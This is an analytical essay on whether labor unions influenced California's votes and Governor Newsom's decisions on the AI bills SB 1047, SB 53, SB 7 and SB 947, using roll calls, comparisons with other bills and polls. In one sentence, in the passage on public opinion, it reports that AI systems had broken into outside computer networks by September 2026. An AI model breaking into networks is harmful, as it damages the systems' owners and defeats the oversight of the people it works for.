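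That favors the political reading, but Newsom did not sign only what the industry approved. He signed SB 53 although the Chamber, TechNet and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed it and OpenAI had warned him by letter about duplicate requirements. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, told Reuters that the bill's biggest danger was the precedent it set for states to lead, as GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reported. The protection for whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law also survived, over the employers' objections and in line with the Working Group's advice. Meta, which had fought SB 1047, called the new law "a positive step" after he signed it, but by then it could no longer stop the law and had reasons to be gracious.

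The view that Newsom decided on the merits is also more plausible if his remarks at Dreamforce count among his reasons. There he had worried about open source and competitiveness, and SB 53 is much gentler on both. A governor who had spent his career around technology companies could sincerely share their view of what would hurt them, and his decisions would then look the same as if he had given in to pressure. Readers could not tell from any document he published which of these had happened.

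Changes in Washington and Sacramento probably mattered as well. In 2024 Newsom could point to the federal AI Safety Institute, which was developing guidance on national security risks. By September 2025 he was writing about the absence of national standards, the condition under which he had said California might act alone. SB 53 was also based on a report he had ordered from people he had chosen, and his staff had helped settle the bill's wording, so a second veto would have rejected his own administration's work.

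## Whether union support affected the Legislature

Both of Wiener's bills passed the Legislature with votes to spare, so union support could have decided the result only if it won them many votes. The table shows how many it would have had to win, counting every seat because an absence has the same effect as a no vote.

| Final vote | Ayes | Noes | No vote | Ayes it could have lost and still passed | Compared with two-thirds |
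|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, Assembly, 28 August 2024 | 48 | 16 | 16 | 7 | 6 short |
| SB 1047, Senate, 29 August 2024 | 30 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 3 over |
| SB 53, Assembly, 12 September 2025 | 59 | 7 | 14 | 18 | 5 over |
| SB 53, Senate, 13 September 2025 | 29 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 2 over |

Legislative support for the bills was weakest in the Assembly in 2024, where SB 1047 would have failed if eight of its 48 supporters had not voted.

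LegiScan's total for the Assembly vote on SB 53 has 14 more ayes, and no more noes, than the 45 to 7 in the staff paper that the Office of Senate Floor Analyses wrote for the last Senate vote. According to the staff paper, the roll call was not yet available. Members can apparently add their votes later in the day. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) for 28 August, the day SB 1047 passed, has several pages near the end listing members' ayes and noes on bills from earlier in the session. If the 14 votes for SB 53 were added in the same way, they came after the bill had the 41 it needed and could not have affected the outcome. Those members still put themselves on record for a bill that had the support of both the state labor federation and the California Democratic Party, and either group's support could have been the reason.

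SB 53 passed both houses with enough votes to override a veto, while SB 1047 did so only in the Senate. These totals poorly predict an override, since a Democrat can vote for a colleague's bill without being willing to override a Democratic governor. After the 2024 veto, SB 1047 went back to the Senate, and LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024) lists its last status as "Consideration of Governor's veto pending". Legislators had two months, until 30 November, to override the veto. Unions that wanted to save the bill could have pressed for a vote in that time, but none took place.

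### What the dates rule out

SAG-AFTRA's public support came too late to change any votes on SB 1047. The union could still have spoken to legislators privately in August, but it had a more urgent bill before them, AB 2602, its own bill on digital replicas. On the day the Assembly passed SB 1047, the Assembly also suspended one of its rules to take up the Senate's changes to AB 2602.

SEIU California is the only union known to have backed SB 1047 before a floor vote. Its support was on record by 18 June 2024, after the Senate had first passed the bill, so it could have influenced the votes in three Assembly committees and on the Assembly floor, and the Senate's second vote.

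The three labor bodies had registered their support for SB 53 by 9 September 2025 at the latest. By then the bill had won seven of the ten votes it needed to reach the governor. Only one legislator voted no across the seven, in the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 29 August. The unions may well have been listed as supporters for some of those votes, but it is hard to argue that the bill needed their support.

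### Why the Senate's opposition grew

In both years the Senate was nearly unanimous in May and more divided in the final vote. The vote on SB 1047 went from 32–1 to 30–9, and the vote on SB 53 from 37–0 to 29–8.

The Senate's 2025 shift is stronger evidence than its 2024 shift that senators changed their positions. Only three senators, Sabrina Cervantes, Monique Limón and Eloise Gómez Reyes, missed the May 2025 vote, so at least five of the eight who voted no in September had voted for SB 53 in May. In 2024, seven senators did not vote in May, so nearly all the later no votes may have come from senators who had never supported SB 1047.

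SB 53 gained its rules on frontier models only in the summer of 2025. The unions continued to support the bill after that change, and it passed even though at least five senators withdrew their support.

Judging by two earlier votes, most of the senators who left were probably Republicans. When the Senate Appropriations Committee approved SB 1047 on 16 May 2024, its five Democrats voted yes and its two Republicans, Brian Jones and Kelly Seyarto, did not vote, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024). A year later, both Republicans voted for an early version of SB 53, as did the four committee Democrats still in the Senate. Every legislator who signed on to either bill as an author was a Democrat.

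A Republican who turned against SB 53 in September was probably never open to persuasion by SEIU. The senators whom unions could have influenced were Democrats, who mostly supported both bills throughout. Unions may have kept these allies from defecting, or the allies may simply have agreed with Wiener, and the voting pattern is consistent with both explanations.

### The Assembly on 28 August 2024

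The Assembly vote on SB 1047 is the best place to look for pressure on Democrats, because the Assembly voted on dozens of other bills the same day. Seventy-seven members answered the roll call that morning, 60 Democrats and 17 Republicans, and two others were absent because of illness. Fourteen of the day's other bills that drew at least ten noes make a fair comparison. On average, they received about 58 ayes, and fewer than five of the 77 members did not vote. None received fewer than 52 ayes or had more than nine members not voting.

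SB 1047 had fewer ayes (48) and more missing votes (13). The table compares it with four of those bills and an uncontested AI bill.

| Bill | Subject | Ayes | Noes | Of the 77, did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Frontier AI models | 48 | 16 | 13 |
| AB 2347 | Summary court proceedings | 52 | 16 | 9 |
| SB 1216 | Transportation | 54 | 18 | 5 |
| SB 227 | Unemployment | 59 | 15 | 3 |
| AB 2525 | State highways | 61 | 16 | 0 |
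| SB 942 | Disclosure of AI-generated content | 73 | 0 | 4 |

The sitting ran until 10:30 p.m., so some of the 13 may have been out of the room. But members could apparently add their votes afterwards, and 13 is well above the usual number. The unanimous vote on SB 942 suggests that the Assembly had no general objection to regulating AI.

At least 12 of the 60 Democrats present that morning did not vote for SB 1047, even if all 48 ayes came from Democrats. On the same day, 59 Democrats and no Republicans voted for SB 227, Senator María Elena Durazo's bill to add a chapter on unemployment, a core labor issue, to the state Labor Code. At least 11 of those 59 did not vote for SB 1047, although SEIU had publicly supported it since June.

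These Democrats were under pressure from the technology industry and from Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress. They could avoid offending either side by not voting, but an abstention still counted against the bill.

The only record of SEIU's work on SB 1047 is its name on lists of supporters, which is weak evidence that it supplied eight votes. SEIU's support may still have mattered. Without it, 20 Democrats might have sat out, and the bill would have died on the floor. A call from SEIU to a few wavering members could have made a large difference without being recorded.

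### Did labor's friends vote differently?

The obvious test is whether legislators who side with unions more often were also more likely to vote for Wiener's bills. Union scorecards, which grade legislators on the votes a union cares about, make this easier to check.

The Senate's spring votes on SB 53 can't show whether closeness to labor affected how senators voted, because everyone who voted in May supported the bill, including Durazo, who had carried the unemployment bill, and Jones, the Republican. The final votes did divide the Senate, but if the split was by party, comparing senators by their closeness to labor would mostly show the difference between Democrats and Republicans.

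The comparison therefore has to be made among Democrats, and the Assembly's August 2024 vote on SB 1047 is the one where enough of them withheld support to make it worthwhile. The vote on SB 227 reveals too little about differences among Democrats, because all but one of those present voted for it. It does show that ordinary sympathy with labor was not enough to secure a vote for SB 1047.

Even a finer measure would not show whether union support changed votes. Democrats with high marks from unions also tend to favor regulating large companies, and they would probably have backed SB 1047 without union support. A union might also endorse a bill because the legislators it works with already support it. Scorecards leave out what happened before the vote, such as a chair agreeing to hear a bill or a member dropping an amendment. Evidence that members changed position after a union endorsed a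 bill would help isolate the endorsement's effect, but the dates of the endorsements are mostly too vague to establish this.

AB 288, a bill on union elections that the Federation and SEIU California sponsored in 2025, won 68 votes in the Assembly, nine more than SB 53. The two bills dealt with very different subjects, so the gap can't measure the effect of sponsorship, but it suggests that labor did not use its full influence to pass SB 53.

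### Why the money can't settle it

Comparing the unions' lobbying spending with the technology companies' would reveal little about these two bills. California requires organisations that lobby the state to report their spending and name the bills they lobbied on, but the reports do not divide the spending by bill. SEIU California's total for 2025 would cover SB 53, AB 288 and everything else it worked on, and totals for Google or the California Chamber of Commerce would be just as mixed. An organisation that sent one email about SB 53 and one that assigned three lobbyists to it could file similar reports.

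Campaign contributions are even less directly connected to the vote. They go to candidates, not bills, and a company or union with business before the Legislature every year has many reasons to give. If members who received more money from unions were more likely to vote for SB 1047, the money could have influenced them, or unions could have given to people who already agreed with them.

### Where the eleven extra votes came from

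SB 53 received 11 more yes votes in the Assembly than SB 1047 and nine fewer no votes. Union support does not explain the gain, because it did not grow. Three labor bodies registered support for SB 53, while the sponsors of SB 1047 had claimed the support of five unions.

Three other things did change:

- **The bill.** SB 53 left out the provisions that opponents had fought hardest.
- **The opposition.** It had softened, and Anthropic had endorsed the bill.
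- **The Assembly.** An election had taken place in between. Cervantes, Reyes, Tim Grayson and Megan Dahle, for example, were in the Assembly in August 2024 and in the Senate by the following May.

Because of the third change, the difference between the two totals doesn't show that the same people changed their minds. A comparison within 2025 avoids this problem. The Assembly's privacy committee voted for SB 53 by 10 to 0 in July, with five members not voting. On 11 September, after amendments had weakened the bill, the committee voted for it again by 12 to 1, with two not voting. The numbers are small, and members can miss committee votes for reasons unrelated to the bill. Still, the votes fit the view that concessions to business won over members, and there was no comparable gain when a union began supporting the bill.

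The Assembly's leaders also wanted the bill to pass. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, presented it on the floor. Between 5 and 12 September the Legislature suspended its rules three times to get the bill through in time, once for the final amendments, once before the last committee hearing and once for the floor vote. Such suspensions are routine at the end of a session, when the Assembly waives its rules for long lists of bills at a time, but a bill the majority's leaders disliked could easily have missed the deadline.

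Union influence might have mattered most, and would be hardest to see, in legislative leaders' decisions about which bills to take up. A labor federation with more than 1,300 member unions doesn't need to win over individual legislators if the leaders already see its support as a reason to find time for a bill. But the leaders had other reasons to move quickly, including a report the governor had commissioned and a bill his office had helped revise.

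The bill's text shows what each side obtained from the Legislature better than the votes do. It includes labor's CalCompute seats and the September amendments that the bill's opponents won.

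## Whether union support affected the governor

Newsom could have vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 whether he ignored unions or listened to them but was under stronger pressure from others in 2024. His decisions on other AI bills that unions wanted are a useful comparison because they often involved the same unions and trade associations.

### Six other bills

Three of the six bills came out of SAG-AFTRA's campaign over digital replicas. The Los Angeles Times reported that the union had helped draft AB 2602, which covers replica clauses in contracts, and that the Senate passed it 37 to 1. Some technology companies had urged caution about overregulation. The newspaper mentioned no opposition from the film studios, whose 2023 contract with the union already had similar rules. Newsom signed AB 2602 together with AB 1836, which covers replicas of dead performers. In October 2025 he signed SB 683,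 which lets a court order an unauthorised replica taken down while a case is pending. According to TheWrap, the union's president thanked its staff for helping to "draft, promote and lobby" for that law.

AB 2286 would have required a trained person aboard heavy driverless trucks. The Teamsters backed it and the companies developing the trucks opposed it. Newsom vetoed it the day before he vetoed SB 1047.

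The other two bills deal with automated management. SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act" of 2025, would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire a worker. It reached Newsom in the same month as SB 53, and unions campaigned for it far more visibly. In *SB 7 (McNerney)* (2025), a letter of 3 October, Lorena Gonzalez, the Federation's president, and the leaders of 36 other organisations asked Newsom to sign. Nineteen of the 37 were unions or union councils, including SEIU's state council and the UFCW's Western States Council. No union had signed the coalition letter for SB 53 nine days earlier.

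Business groups also lobbied hard against SB 7. Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI* describes a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce that was still writing to legislators the week the bill passed. One of the coalition's main complaints was that SB 7 treated independent contractors like employees. Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025, two weeks after he signed SB 53.

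On 30 September 2026, Newsom signed Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 947, which bans firing by algorithm. McNerney also wrote SB 7, which the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) called a previous version of SB 947 in a press release that day. *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's staff paper for a hearing on 10 June, lists more than 50 opponents. They include the California Chamber, TechNet and Chamber of Progress, which had all objected to SB 53 too. Uber, hospitals, grocers and several associations of local governments, whose members would have had to follow the rules as employers, are also on the list.

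| Bill | Union role | Organised industry opposition at the time of decision | Newsom's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2602 (2024) | SAG-AFTRA helped draft it | None clearly on record; some technology companies had pushed back | Signed |
| AB 1836 (2024) | SAG-AFTRA testified and lobbied | None clearly on record | Signed |
| AB 2286 (2024) | Teamsters backed it | Yes | Vetoed |
| SB 7 (2025) | The Federation's own bill; 19 labor bodies wrote to Newsom | Yes | Vetoed |
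| SB 683 (2025) | SAG-AFTRA helped draft it and lobbied | None on record | Signed |
| SB 947 (2026) | The Federation and the Teamsters sponsored it | Yes in June; probably still in September | Signed |

### Counting the signatures

Newsom signed one of the three of these bills that industry groups opposed, and all three that had no organised opposition on record. He seems to give unions what they want when business doesn't object.

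The evidence that industry opposition influenced Newsom's vetoes is thin. Industry opposed three of the six bills, and he vetoed two of those three. Only three of the 15 possible pairs of vetoes consist entirely of opposed bills, but that means this result would still have come up one time in five if opposition had made no difference to him.

Industry could appear to have a veto over Newsom or little influence on him, depending on how one bill is classified. Legislators weakened SB 947 after the June list, so the Chamber and its allies may have lost interest in fighting it by September. If they had, Newsom signed all four unopposed bills and neither of the two opposed ones, a pattern that chance would produce only one time in 15. If SB 947 still counts as opposed, and the technology companies' complaints about AB 2602 count as organised opposition, he signed two of the four opposed bills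 and both of the others. Chance would produce that pattern two times in five.

Some evidence supports keeping SB 947 among the opposed bills. Liz Shuler, president of the national AFL-CIO, said in the Federation's press release that the 2026 laws passed despite "a massive corporate lobbying campaign and millions of dollars spent to defeat them". She had an interest in making the victory look hard-won, but the June list makes her claim believable.

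The count also can't show whether union support mattered, because unions backed all six bills. It can show only how much opposition mattered. Measuring the effect of union support would require a comparison with AI bills that unions stayed out of, and Newsom signs plenty of bills without their help. On the day he vetoed SB 7, he signed a law on chatbots that act as companions to children, as Elletson (2025) reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*. According to KALW's *Newsom signs more than 1,000 bills as he ends his final term* (2026), he received about 7,800 bills in eight years and signed about 6,750, or 87 percent. He signed four of the six bills here, or about 67 percent, which is no sign that union backing improves a bill's chances, though unions tend to need the most help on bills that somebody powerful dislikes.

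### From SB 7 to SB 947

The two automated-management bills are the closest parallel to SB 1047 and SB 53. In each pair, Newsom vetoed a bill as too broad and signed a narrower one from the same author a year later. He also used similar language, complaining that SB 1047 applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model and that SB 7 imposed notice requirements on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools".

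Newsom told legislators that he shared McNerney's worry about unregulated software harming workers, but he had several objections to SB 7. The bill would have barred employers from relying mainly on customer ratings when making decisions about workers, which he thought could stop companies from rewarding their best performers. He also wanted to see how well the state privacy agency's upcoming regulations worked before adding a law. McNerney promised to work with the governor's office on a new version for 2026.

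| | SB 7 (vetoed 2025) | SB 947 in June 2026 | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Nearly all employment decisions, including hiring, promotion and job assignments | Mostly discipline and termination, with limits on using personal data to set pay | Mostly discipline and termination |
| Notice to workers | Before an employer used a system, as well as after | After a decision | After a decision |
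| Independent contractors | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Enforcement | Penalties and other relief | Public officials, or a lawsuit by the worker or union | Public officials only |

The description of SB 7 and of the signed law comes mainly from National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). According to the article, SB 947 takes effect on 1 July 2027 and requires an employer who relies mainly on a system's output to have a person corroborate it. The employer can't use output that this person finds wrong or misleading. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) lists the labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors as the enforcers.

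By June, McNerney had dropped the advance notices that Newsom singled out in 2025. Coverage of contractors, which the Chamber had complained about in 2025, and the right to sue were removed later. "It should be a stronger bill," Gonzalez said in Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026), before defending what remained of it.

Union support was strong for both SB 7 and SB 947. The Federation backed both bills and business groups fought both, so neither the support nor the opposition can explain why the governor changed his answer. The text had changed in the direction he and the business groups had asked for, which is enough to explain it. The unions had also changed their tactics between the two bills.

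### The threat over 2028

Newsom leaves office in January 2027 and may run for president in 2028. On 4 February 2026, labor leaders from Nevada and other states that vote early in the Democratic primaries said he would need to be tougher on the technology industry to win their support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Unions From Early Primary States Heap Pressure on Newsom Over AI* (2026). The national AFL-CIO and the California Federation took part in the campaign. A Newsom spokesperson replied that no governor had done more to regulate AI "in a way that protects workers without killing jobs or innovation", according to San Jose Inside's *Union Leaders Tell Newsom to Regulate AI*.

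Newsom signed seven of the nine union-backed AI bills that then reached him, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). The two he vetoed concerned health care. SB 903 would have stopped employers from replacing mental health workers with AI, and AB 2575 would have protected health care workers who refused to follow an AI recommendation.

This episode looks more like union influence over Newsom than anything else in these three years. Unions made a public demand, threatened consequences if he refused, and got most of what they asked for, including a version of a bill he had rejected a year before. If the whole 2026 list counts as opposed by industry, he signed seven of the eleven contested labor bills in the comparison, versus neither of the two before 2026.

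The victories are smaller than they sound, though. Several of the bills had lost much of their original content before Newsom saw them.

| Bill | Sponsor | Earlier version | What Newsom signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 951 | The Federation | At least 90 days' written notice before any displacement of workers by technology | Extra details about automation in the notices that employers must already give before mass layoffs |
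| AB 1331 | The Federation and the Teamsters | A ban on monitoring workers in off-duty areas, including their homes and vehicles | A ban on AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms |
| AB 2148 | California Federation of Teachers | Protection for education staff who refused to use a technology, or whom an employer punished on the basis of AI output | A rule that public school employees and contractors must be people |

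Other union bills kept more of their purpose. AB 1883 bans using AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems, except for safety. AB 1979, sponsored by the California Nurses Association, requires a licensed professional to make clinical care decisions. SB 928 prevents the California State University from replacing its faculty with AI. AB 1609, a Communications Workers of America bill, gives customers the right to reach a human representative within 15 minutes.

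Newsom was also willing to annoy unions that September. Walters (2026) argued in an opinion column, *Gavin Newsom paddles to the political right with 3 notable vetoes*, that his vetoes of bills on pensions, working from home and the environment had pleased the right and angered some unions. If Newsom had only wanted labor's support for 2028, he would probably have signed the pension bill. He may have judged that AI was the issue on which the public sided with unions, in which case his ambition and the unions' pressure pushed him in the same direction and their effects can't be separated. An AFL-CIO spokesperson told Johnson it was too soon to talk about an endorsement.

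There is little evidence that union pressure influenced Newsom's decision to sign SB 53. No union is known to have threatened him over the bill, and no union's 2028 endorsement was publicly at stake when he signed it. The unions' 2026 campaign began after he vetoed two union-backed bills, and it concerned firing, surveillance and staffing. That kind of pressure may be what it takes for unions to influence Newsom, but they didn't use it for SB 1047 or SB 53.

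### The auditing laws of 2026

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two separate follow-up bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a system of independent auditors for AI. SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to approve and regulate outside organisations that assess the risks of AI systems, and to settle the criteria by 1 January 2028. AB 1405 requires the agency to keep a register of AI auditors, who must be independent of the companies they examine. Together the laws restore some of the provisions for outside checks that SB 53 lost in its last amendments, but not SB 1047's yearly audit of each large developer.

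No union position on either auditing bill stands out from that year's labor campaign. Lost Coast Outpost mentions the two bills separately from the labor bills, as measures that "foster more monitoring of AI models". The Federation may well have filed a letter of support, as it did for SB 53. But the nine bills that unions made a condition of their support for a 2028 presidential run were about people at work, and Newsom signed the auditing laws three weeks before he acted on SB 947. He evidently didn't need the unions' threat to sign a law on the safety of AI models.

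### Cost, Washington and the date

Cost is a common reason for vetoes in California, but it doesn't distinguish these bills well. SB 53 would cost the state little. According to the Assembly labor committee's paper on SB 947, the Department of Industrial Relations had not finished its estimate but would probably need at least millions of dollars a year, and lawsuits would add an unknown amount to the courts' costs. Newsom signed both bills. The courts' costs would have fallen once legislators removed the worker's right to sue from SB 947, which also made the weaker bill easier to sign.

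Newsom increasingly cited federal inaction as a reason for California to regulate AI. He made a milder form of the argument when he signed SB 53 than when he signed SB 947, the day after President Trump and six technology companies announced a voluntary accord for the companies to police themselves. "We have to do a lot more in the absence of federal leadership," he told reporters after signing SB 947, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*, and he left open the possibility of calling a special session of the Legislature on AI. If Congress's inaction was steadily moving him towards state regulation, he would have vetoed more bills in 2024 and signed more in 2026 whatever the unions did.

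Public opinion was changing as well. By September 2026, AI systems had broken into outside computer networks, and the risks were in the news. Lost Coast Outpost cited a Pew survey in which Americans gave job loss as their main reason for worrying about AI. Because all of these pressures grew over time, Newsom had more reasons to sign a bill the later it reached him.

### Polls on SB 1047

Both sides claimed public support in 2024. In their statement on the veto of SB 1047, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action listed "77% of California voters" alongside the unions in the bill's coalition. The figure comes from David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), a poll from the week in May when the Senate passed the bill.

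The poll's question did not name SB 1047. It described a proposal to make companies building the most powerful AI systems test them for safety risks before release. If the tests showed that a system could cause catastrophe, such as shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards", and the attorney general could hold it accountable if it didn't. Respondents read no opposing arguments and nothing about the cost. Few people would oppose a proposal described that way, and some of the 23 percent who didn't say yes may have been unsure.

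The opponents' poll, by contrast, found 46 percent against SB 1047 and 28 percent for it (Rosenblatt 2024, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, a memo by the polling firm Bold Decision). Before answering, respondents read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. They then read that the bill would create a new state agency and require "small startup companies to potentially pay tens of millions of dollars in fines" for not following the orders of "state bureaucrats". They were also told that companies might leave the state, but the question did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or safety tests. The start-up claim was also misleading, given the bill's $100 million cost threshold.

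The American Prospect attributed this poll to the Chamber and quoted Wiener's reaction: "It describes a made-up bill no one is authoring." A Democratic strategist unconnected to the bill told the magazine it was surprising that such a question produced only 46 percent opposition.

Other pollsters tried to present both sides. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favors regulation, included arguments from supporters and opponents in its July poll, *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). For its September poll, AIPI wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University who was skeptical of the bill. Their question, printed in full in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, described the safety protocols, audits, new state board and lawsuits. It gave the opponents' fear for open-source AI and then the supporters' fear of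 cyberattacks and biological weapons. Putting the supporters' argument last may have helped them slightly. Separately, USC Today reported on a university poll that asked about the bill along with several other policies.

The sponsors also paid for a national survey in the week the bill reached Newsom. YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) used much the same wording as the May poll. Economic Security Project Action, the sponsor that commissioned it, reported that 80 percent favored signing the bill in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

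| Poll | When and whom | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | 18–22 May 2024, 800 likely California voters | For | 77% | Not published in its summary |
| AIPI | July 2024, California | Both | 59% | 20% |
| Bold Decision | 9–12 August 2024, 1,005 likely California voters | Against | 28% | 46% |
| YouGov | 11–13 September 2024, 1,136 registered voters nationwide | For | 80% | Not given in the sponsor's summary |
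| AIPI with Dean Ball | 13–14 September 2024, 1,018 likely California voters | Both | 62% | 25% |
| University poll | After the bill passed, California voters | A short description | 56.9% | 14.7% |

When the questions were worded more fairly, about 60 percent of respondents supported the bill and 15 to 25 percent opposed it. That is a comfortable majority but well below the sponsors' figure. Most respondents were also hearing about the bill for the first time. Answers that shift by 50 points with the wording are a poor guide to how people would vote, and a governor could reasonably ignore them.

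One question in the September AIPI poll listed the bill's supporters, including SEIU California, the Los Angeles Times, Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk, and opponents including Pelosi and the mayor of San Francisco. Forty-eight percent sided with the supporters and 33 percent with the critics, a narrower margin than on the first question. Because SEIU was one name in a long list, the result is almost no evidence of whether voters cared what a union thought. It does suggest that a list of famous backers did not add to the bill's appeal.

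Polls on who should act differed just as much. Bold Decision found that voters preferred federal to state policy on AI by 51 to 25 percent. When AIPI and Ball asked what California should do if Congress did not act, 47 percent wanted the state to lead and 34 percent wanted only the federal government to act. Congress did not act, so the second question was closer to the choice Newsom faced.

### Three accounts of the two outcomes

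Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the veto on the technology industry's power and called it a "dangerous disconnect between public interest and policy action". The polls support part of her view, as do the vetoes of AB 2286 and SB 7, on which organised companies prevailed over organised workers. Newsom's 2026 signatures are harder to reconcile with it, since more than 50 business and local government groups were on record against SB 947. Someone who holds Olle's view could reply that industry had already used its power to shape the bills' text. In that case, the theory explains a veto and a signature equally well, so the number of signatures can't confirm or refute it.

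Supporters of SB 53 tended to credit the range of people behind it. A California Senate press release on its passage quotes a UC Berkeley academic and the head of Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment group. But the coalition for SB 1047 in 2024 was larger by most measures. Its sponsors counted more than 70 academics, 120 employees of frontier AI companies and 180 artists, as well as more unions than registered for SB 53. They also counted over 4,000 supporters who called the governor's office that September, but Newsom vetoed the bill. If broad support helped SB 53, it was because a large AI company joined, not because of the number of supporters.

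The third account credits Anthropic's endorsement and the amendments. The two usually appear together, but the amendments seem to deserve more of the credit. Anthropic's position changed less than it appeared to, since the sponsors reported in 2024 that the company thought SB 1047 "good on balance", and that had not been enough to get the bill signed. SB 947 helps separate the two factors because Newsom signed it although no AI developer is known to have endorsed it. Both SB 947 and SB 53 were narrower than their predecessors, and each bill's author had promised to consult the governor's office.

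Under this third account, unions could still have mattered by making a second attempt possible. The Federation did that for the ban on firing by algorithm, reviving it within months of the veto with the same author and accepting cuts it disliked. For the frontier bills, Wiener and the sponsoring advocacy groups did that work, and labor's part in 2025 was to remain listed as a supporter.
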